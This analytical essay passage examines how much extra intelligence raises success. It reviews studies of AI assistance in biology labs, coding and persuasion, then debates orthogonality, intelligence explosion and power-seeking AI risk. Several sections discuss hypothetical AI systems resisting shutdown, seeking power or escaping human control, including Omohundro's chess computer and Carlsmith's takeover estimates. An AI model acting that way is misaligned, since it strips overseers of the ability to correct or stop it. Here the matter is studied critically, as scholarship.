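How much a person gains from extra skill depends on their resources, as it did for Nadia and Omar. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, starts from this idea in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay about how much good AI could do if it were more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Economists call the gain from an extra unit of an input its "marginal return". An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring another pilot. Amodei proposes asking about "the marginal returns to intelligence" and looking for whatever limits progress when intelligence is plentiful.

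He names five limits:

- Cells, animals and machines take time to respond, so some experiments can't go faster however clever the experimenter is.
- Some fields lack data. Particle physicists can't deduce what only a larger accelerator could show them.
- Some systems are unpredictable because tiny errors of measurement grow quickly, as in the motion of three bodies that attract one another.
- People impose laws and customs, such as the rules for testing new drugs, and may refuse a treatment that works.
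- Physical laws set some limits that nobody can get round, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects that intelligence will make it possible to get around some of these limits over time. For example, researchers might learn to use cells in a dish for an experiment that used to require live animals. He predicts that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years, about ten times the usual pace. One of his reasons is that a small number of scientists make many of the most important discoveries, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. This is a fair point, but successful scientists also attract money and gifted students, so part of their later success may come from better resources.

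Unlike "greater intelligence achieves more", the forecast is informative because it specifies a field, a size and a period. It would be wrong if AI systems became as capable as Amodei imagines and medicine kept improving at its present rate. It is still a judgement by someone whose company sells AI, and he didn't derive the factor of ten from measurements. Researchers have since measured how access to capable AI systems affects people and organisations, and their results show some of the limits he described.

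### Novices in a biology laboratory

Language models have outperformed experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting biology experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ability helps beginners at the laboratory bench. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive and assembling pieces of DNA.

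The main measure was whether people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual standard. The AI group also got further on average, with a higher proportion reaching 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.74 to 2.62.

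The trial is weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19% and 40% on the central tasks, but the observed rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does show that the benefit was far smaller than the models' scores on written tests might have suggested. Current models are more capable than the ones in the trial.

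The experiment measured how much an able system helped people, which is different from how able the system is. A beginner with a brilliant surgeon on the telephone still has to perform the operation, and may not know which details to mention. Participants in the laboratory had similar difficulties. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which beginners were poorly placed to notice. People who used the models more heavily didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how to handle a dish without contaminating it.

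In the group without AI, participants who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The association was almost as strong in the AI group, but there it could have been due to chance. This is a small piece of evidence for the effect claim in its narrow sense, since everyone in a group had the same equipment and time. There is no sign in these results that access to a capable model made up for weaker reasoning.

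### More code, but few more releases

Professional programmers know their work well, so they should be better placed to benefit from AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that carry out a whole assignment alone.

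The combined effect of all the tools shrank as the work came closer to a finished product:

| Measure | Level after adopting the tools, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen, but total use of new apps in the three months after their release had not. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

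The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide what to build and prepare it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It would be 0 for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If we give the two inputs equal weight, a simple formula with an elasticity of 0.25 is

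output = (½ c⁻³ + ½ h⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *c* is the amount of code and *h* is the human work on later stages. If both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21, and ten times as much code raises it to 1.26. No amount of code can raise it any further than that unless *h* also rises. Doubling both inputs, however, doubles output.

The formula shows how an enormous gain in one ability can have a modest effect on success. The limit would disappear if AI systems became good enough to review code and judge what users want, because they would then add to *h* as well. The small rise in releases therefore reflects the present division of labour, and we can't infer from it how much a system that did every stage would achieve.

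The comparison of 180% more commits with 30% more releases slightly exaggerates the loss. As Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. Without those agents, the comparison is between 140% and 30%, which is still a large gap. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, perhaps just before a busy period. The researchers checked for this by examining developers who adopted ordinary tools without AI, and found very small effects. They had no direct measure of software quality, and their data leave out most of the programs that companies write for their own use.

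### Persuading people by text

In the laboratory and on GitHub, AI helped people who did the rest of the work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested what AI systems achieve by themselves. In their first three experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift compared with people who had a chat about a neutral subject:

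| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in an earlier persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments appeared more persuasive than AI once the researchers allowed for chance.

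A fourth experiment tested whether AI could also get people to act. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7p. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

Much of the advantage came from speed. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted success better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

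Whether this result supports the effect claim depends on whether speed counts as cognitive ability. Many intelligence tests have time limits, so a narrow definition could reasonably include speed. Under Yudkowsky's definition, time is a resource, and AI was no better than a well-prepared debater when both had equal time and wrote equally long messages. The distinction doesn't matter to a charity that wants donations, but it does to anyone who cites the result as evidence that AI reasons its way to better arguments.

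AI's success in a conversation is also different from the benefit to whoever uses it. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the experiments on attitudes. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. A campaign that needs votes tomorrow could gain a lot from the AI system, whereas one that hopes to change a country's opinions over a decade might gain very little. Either campaign might gain nothing if its opponents use a similar system.

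### Extrapolating beyond the human range

The evidence on people covers only the human range of ability, so anyone who asserts statement (f), that ability goes on raising success beyond that range, has to extrapolate. In the discussion of *The Futility of Intelligence*, Yvain extrapolated from the low end of the scale. He argued that a dog would make a terrible general, and so, to a decreasing degree, would a chimpanzee, a five-year-old child and probably a healthy adult with an IQ of 75. They would also be bad mathematicians, politicians and chefs. Training wouldn't solve the problem, since a dog would learn nothing from having Carl von Clausewitz's *On War* read to it. Humans didn't evolve a separate ability for submarine warfare, so Yvain attributed our superiority there to general intelligence. He then argued that we should expect a pattern that holds below an IQ of about 100 to continue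 above it, unless we have a reason to think otherwise.

Yvain's series supports the effect claim in its narrow sense, because it compares minds across many tasks and allows for training. But its steps differ in kind. The step from the dog to the child includes acquiring language, which Vinding thinks can happen only once. The step from an IQ of 75 to 100 is a better guide to what further gains would bring. The large studies of Americans and Britons suggest that the benefits continue somewhat above 100, but a machine that reasons far better than any person is well outside that range.

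The commenter who suspected that very clever people are lonely also gave a deeper reason for doubt. They described IQ as roughly how fast someone picks up and uses helpful information and ways of thinking, and suggested that people learn the most valuable of these first. In a thought experiment, people can hold fifteen things in mind at once instead of about seven, live to 140 and stay at school until they are 45. One of them, brought to our world, might take it over, or might rise quickly, learn what other experts know and then do nothing remarkable.

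In checkers, or draughts, intelligence beyond the level needed for perfect play does not improve the result against a perfect opponent. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues announced a proof that the game always ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Someone who looked up the right moves could therefore draw with Omega, the all-knowing being from Ngo's example. The commenter wondered whether dealing with the world might be similar, so that a long but finite list of ordinary skills would get an agent most of what anyone could achieve.

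Some tasks clearly have ceilings, and people have reached a few of them. An adult can't beat a sensible child at noughts and crosses, for example. But the existence of a ceiling doesn't show that humans are near it. Chess must also have a best possible result, but a century of professional play didn't bring grandmasters close to it. Programs that run on an ordinary phone now beat the world champion easily. In the persuasion experiments, the best human persuader shifted opinions by an estimated 9.9 points and AI shifted them by 13.9, so humans hadn't reached the ceiling there either, although the difference came largely from speed.

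Success on a long task can also keep rising when there is little room left to improve on each small step. Suppose a project has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 96% of steps right completes the project 1.7% of the time. At 98% accuracy, it succeeds 13% of the time, at 99%, 37%, and at 99.5%, 61%. The gains on the whole project grow each time, even though each improvement in accuracy is smaller than the one before. Anyone who tested the agent only on single steps would conclude that its returns were diminishing. If people could correct mistakes along the way, the early gains would be larger and the later ones smaller.

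Uncertainty, by contrast, reduces how much ability adds to success. A perfect reasoner can't predict a fair lottery, and a general who knows everything about tactics still can't see through fog. In such cases, extra ability helps only with finding ways to get better information or choosing a plan that works whatever happens. The benefit will vary between games, laboratories and elections.

Researchers can measure this variation by giving a series of increasingly capable AI models the same task and resources, which they can't do with people beyond the human range of ability. Demirer and colleagues provide a first example, using developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code soon after its release. The tool's effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the company's leading models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 replaced them. However, the developers may also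 have been learning to use the tool, and commits are an early stage of the work. Repeating the comparison with finished products, and with models that do the whole job themselves, would show whether the returns to ability continue, shrink or stop for each kind of work.

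## Whether arguments about superintelligent AI keep to one meaning

Many arguments that superintelligent AI would be dangerous combine two theses. The first is that an AI system able to improve its own intelligence may do so repeatedly, in the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good described in 1965. The second is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

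If both theses are true, an AI system might become too intelligent for people to control while pursuing a goal they would hate. But the theses support this conclusion only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both.

### The charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the meaning changes. They reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

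1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction.

They accept both premises, but each in a different sense. The first is about general intelligence, the kind humans have and more of it. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways of reaching a goal without questioning it. Combining them would be an equivocation, like arguing that feathers are light and nothing light is dark, so no feathers are dark.

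Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them for ethical reasons. Someone raised to count grains of sand could decide that it was a waste of a life. An intellect that far exceeds ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

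Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Chess programs have a lot of it but are not dangerous, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro imagined a chess computer that becomes dangerous when it works out that it would win more games if it had more electricity and nobody could switch it off. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer has looked beyond the game and reconsidered what is relevant, which they take to be a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep deciding which problem to solve and may give up a battle to win the war.

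They see no reason why an AI system that can widen its view that far should stop before it questions its final goal. They imagine a vastly improved program for the board game Go. On the standard view, the program can work out that it won't win if someone turns it off, but it can't realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, a limit they find arbitrary.

Vinding's dilemma contrasts success with the cognitive abilities that may produce it, whereas Müller and Cannon contrast abilities that include reflecting on one's goals with abilities that don't. They cite both Legg and Hutter's definition and Bostrom's as examples of instrumental intelligence, although the first is broad and the second narrow.

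### One sense for both premises

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out what would bring about a given result. He deliberately leaves out richer ideas of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this man irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning.

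With this definition, the first premise is that AI far better than people at prediction and planning is a realistic prospect, and that people couldn't control it. The second is that any level of skill at prediction and planning can go with almost any goal. Both premises now use "intelligence" in the same sense. The definition doesn't weaken the first premise, because a system has to predict what people will do and plan around it to outmanoeuvre them, but doesn't have to consider whether its goal is worthwhile.

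Müller and Cannon's own example supports this reply. The general gives up a battle to win the war. If she asked whether her country should be fighting at all, she might become a pacifist, but she wouldn't become better at winning. Widening one's view to achieve a goal is therefore a different ability from questioning the goal, and the distinction isn't arbitrary.

Müller and Cannon also suggest that a system couldn't understand people without understanding ethics. That is probably right, but a fraudster has to understand why people keep promises, and this doesn't make him honest. When one of them presented the paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a reader made the same point, that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it.

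Another reader in that discussion asked people to imagine that everyone they love is in a secret prison and will be tortured forever unless white wins a certain game of Go, and that the people around the board are simulations who feel nothing. Someone who believed this would bribe or attack the opponent without hesitation, while still understanding what honour is. A system whose only goal was to win at Go would behave the same way without believing any of this.

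Bostrom's definition of intelligence makes the orthogonality thesis nearly true by definition. Similarly, driving skill is compatible with almost any destination because it is the ability to get a car where the driver wants to go. But Bostrom's definition also makes the first premise a very strong version of the effect claim. The premise then implies that enough skill at prediction and planning would put a system beyond everyone else's control, whatever resources they have.

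Bostrom expects better reasoning generally to make agents more likely to achieve their goals, but he allows for exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may have little use for intelligence of its own, and thinking takes time and energy. The young sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom expects enormous gains mainly when an agent has nearly unlimited ambitions and a chance to become the first superintelligence. Finding out whether anyone could reach that position by reasoning well requires the kind of evidence that researchers have gathered on people and AI systems.

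Even when the word keeps one meaning, there is also a gap between the premises, because the first is about what is realistic and the second is about what is possible in principle. Similarly, knowing that a surgeon of any ability could support any football team doesn't tell us how many surgeons in Liverpool support Everton. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower orthogonality thesis partly by citing AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. A LessWrong reader likewise offered a version of AIXI as a clear example of a superintelligence with a fixed goal. The paper's defender replied that AIXI can't reason about goals at all.

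A forecast depends more on which systems people will build than on which are possible, as the philosopher David Chalmers points out in *The Singularity* (2010). He accepts that a mind could keep its goals separate from its reasoning, at least in limited systems, but he doubts that all AI systems will work this way, or that it is an effective way to build AI. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one that shares human values. The risk depends much more on this engineering claim than on whether such a superintelligence is possible.

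### Whether a superintelligent system would revise its goals

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, also argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so, but expects it to change the goal only rarely. The system needs a standard to compare two goals. If it wants as many paperclips as possible, it will judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by how many paperclips would result, and keeping its current goal will usually produce more.

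In exceptional cases, a system that aims to maximize paperclips would change its goal. Suppose a more powerful system threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first system adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The first system switches because doing so leads to more paperclips, so even this change serves its old goal.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the system couldn't see that, by some more fundamental standard, ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a system which changed for this reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips, only the goal of making them until it found something worthier.

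If this answer is accepted, no evidence could count against the claim. It is like saying that the clever candidate who failed the interview never wanted the job. Häggström admits that the answer is somewhat circular. To test the claim, researchers would have to establish a system's goal first and then check whether the system keeps that goal as it becomes more capable.

His reply to the example of the Go program has a similar limit. He argues that greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. So the program might consider whether killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, and correctly reject the idea, since by "bad" it means "leading to fewer wins at Go". But this argument assumes that "bad" can only mean bad for the agent's own goal, and Müller and Cannon would disagree.

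Häggström accepts that the standard argument would fail if three contested views in moral philosophy were all true: that objective moral truths exist, that every sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that every such agent that knows them acts on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. For example, if the risk would otherwise be 10%, and there is a 20% chance that morality makes superintelligent systems safe in this way, the risk falls to 8%.

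Moral insight might not make superintelligent AI safe, though. Bostrom has suggested that if pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral superintelligence might have reason to replace us with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

### Definition and history in "Playing Taboo with Intelligence"

The web page "Playing Taboo with 'Intelligence'", from Intelligence Explosion, recommends avoiding disputes about words by not using the disputed word. The idea comes from a party game in which players have to describe a word without saying it. For example, two people who disagree about whether a falling tree makes a sound when nobody is there can ask instead whether the air vibrates and whether anybody hears anything. They will probably find that they agree.

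The page adopts Legg and Hutter's definition and says this kind of intelligence let humans dominate all other species. If we follow the page's advice and replace the word with its definition, the claim becomes "humans dominate other species because they can achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The definition settles only what the word means. It is a historical fact that humans have settled almost every environment on land and made spears, boats and farms, and no definition rules out that they could have stayed in one part of Africa.

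The remark's explanation is partly circular, because living and farming nearly everywhere is a large part of what people mean by dominating other species. The definition also doesn't distinguish between reasoning, language and hands as possible causes of human success.

The page's next example has the same weakness. Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would be helpless if someone dropped it in a lake or expected it to find its own electricity. Its lack of limbs is enough to explain this, and Vinding's bodiless head would be helpless in a lake for the same reason.

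The page then switches to Yudkowsky's definition, efficient optimization across domains, to keep wealth from counting as intelligence. It doesn't return to the remark about other species, although the new definition changes the remark's meaning. The remark now implies that humans prevailed because they achieved more than other animals with the same resources. This claim is informative, and evidence could count against it. Small bands of humans with a few stone tools outlived larger predators, which is evidence for it. Modern humans are a poor test because they have far more resources than any other animal.

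The page opens with a story in which Yudkowsky loses patience with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has just argued that no machine could be intelligent. Yudkowsky asks whether Lanier would still say so about a program that rewrote itself, built its own nanotechnology, flew to Alpha Centauri and surrounded a star with machinery to collect its energy. Most people would call such a program intelligent, but agreeing on the word gives us no reason to expect that anyone will build one.

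### Chalmers's self-amplifying capacity

Good's original argument contains a step that is true by definition. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual activities, and pointed out that designing machines is one of these activities. Such a machine must therefore be better than people at designing machines. The definition doesn't guarantee that the machine's successors will keep improving at the same rate.

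Chalmers calls that further assumption the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He separates it from the definitional steps and calls it the most crucial assumption in the argument. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gains start at 10% and halve with each generation, no generation will be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer.

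Chalmers later said he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his article had focused on this thesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) has since attacked the forecast on this kind of ground, arguing that it rests on implausible assumptions about growth. It also explains that anyone who predicts such growth must first specify what quantity will grow.

Chalmers shows that this quantity needn't be intelligence. He restates the argument with two capacities, G and H. A system with more G is better, in at least the same proportion, at creating systems with G. H is something people care about, such as the capacity to do science or wage war, and large enough increases in G bring increases in H. His example of G is programming ability, and H might be some specific kind of reasoning. If we can build systems with more G than we have, G will grow enormously unless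 something prevents it, and H will grow too.

Once we accept these assumptions, the conclusion follows by logic and arithmetic. "A self-amplifying capacity grows" is close to a tautology. Whether G describes any real capacity is an empirical question. Chalmers avoids a further tautology in the words "unless something prevents it" by limiting the exceptions to things that stop systems from using their capacities, such as wars, shortages or a decision not to build a successor. If he had counted anything that prevents the explosion as an exception, his forecast could never have been wrong.

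A second empirical question is which capacities rise with G. Chalmers finds it more plausible that scientific ability will rise with G than that happiness will, though a system that is good at designing other systems might be able to design happy ones. He warns that correlations found among people may not hold among machines. The studies of benchmark scores suggest that many abilities measured by tests rise together in AI models, but the programmers on GitHub who produced far more code released only slightly more software.

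Choosing a particular H also helps with measurement. Suppose successive systems score 10, 100 and 1,000 on some scale. The logarithms of these scores are 1, 2 and 3, so the same progress looks explosive on one scale and steady on the other. This difficulty led Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode?*, to ask what it could mean for intelligence to explode. Chalmers answers that we should use only scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence, but this standard is rather vague for machines unlike any we know. It is easier to agree on how many diseases a system has cured.

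### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Predicting is working out what you will observe before you observe it, and steering is finding actions that lead to an outcome you have chosen. A driver on the way to the airport predicts that a traffic light is about to change, and steers by choosing the right series of turns. Good predictors tend to agree because they are predicting the same world, but drivers who are equally good at steering can head for different places. The two terms are therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis without a change of meaning.

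The word "steering" could reintroduce the tautology. If it means bringing about a chosen outcome, then a system that is better at steering achieves its chosen outcomes more often by definition. But steering could also mean choosing actions well, and a system can do that very well and still fail, as a driver can take the best possible route and miss a flight because of an accident on the motorway. On this second reading, the argument depends on the empirical premise that a system which chooses its actions well enough can defeat people who begin with far greater resources.

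*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an article from the book's online supplement, points out that much the same genes that produced brains able to chip handaxes also produced brains that invented farming, guns and nuclear reactors. People didn't need to evolve a special part of the brain for reactors. This is good evidence that one set of cognitive abilities can serve tasks evolution never selected it for, but weak evidence about the benefits of greater ability, because the brains were much the same throughout.

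The article adds that the book's main argument needs no theory of intelligence, and sums up the danger as "if they make a very smart out-of-control thing, we end up dead". A theory may be unnecessary, since people feared lightning long before they understood electricity. But we still need to know what "out of control" means. If it means that nobody can stop the system, the phrase already includes the system's power, and only its goals remain in doubt. If it means only that nobody is supervising the system, we need a reason to think that people couldn't stop it once they noticed.

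### Tasks, power and capacity

In his 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which give significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. He also requires them to make and carry out plans, and to understand what they could gain from having power over people. He uses these criteria instead of a general scale of intelligence.

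Carlsmith selects the tasks for the power they confer, so "a system that excels at these tasks can gain power" is close to a tautology. But which tasks belong on the list is an empirical question. Excellent research gives little power to someone whose rivals all have equally good researchers, so the tasks that confer power today may confer less once many people have such systems.

Carlsmith also gives the effect claim a probability of its own. He multiplied six estimates for the period to 2070, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold:

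| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in harmful ways, with serious effects | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

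The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Someone who thinks the systems are half as likely to prevail over humanity as Carlsmith did originally can put 20% in the fifth row of the original calculation and get about 2.6%. They can disagree with him about the effects of ability without disputing what intelligence is.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose that people should worry about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. They argue that humans owe their power more to technology than to biology, and that AI tools will make people more powerful too. Changing the word doesn't prevent tautologies either, since "powerful systems can change the world" is as empty as "good goal-achievers achieve their goals". But it draws attention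 to the premise that a highly capable system will also acquire power, which tends to go unnoticed when people talk about intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can often keep systems from acquiring power by limiting what they may do and by keeping humans in charge of important decisions.

They also made two predictions that could prove them wrong. They expect AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The donation experiment, in which AI did better than professional canvassers, is a weak test of the second prediction because participants gave up very little money, and for a charity that many of them may have been glad to support.

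Hanson's argument does not depend on where the power comes from. In the response reprinted in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, he starts from three long trends: human capacity has kept growing, its growth has sped up in bursts such as the arrival of farming and industry, and values have changed faster when capacity has grown faster. People therefore spend more of their lives alongside successors who are more powerful than they are and want different things.

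Instead of the effect claim, Hanson's version needs the premise that successors with greater capacity and different values will harm the people they replace. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Retired people in rich countries have less economic power than younger workers and often disagree with them about politics and religion, yet the workers pay for their pensions. One reader of Hanson's comment replied that human generations differ far less in their values than a person does from a machine that would turn the whole Earth into computers. If so, whether the premise holds for AI depends on how far the values of AI systems will differ from ours, which we can't learn from past generations.
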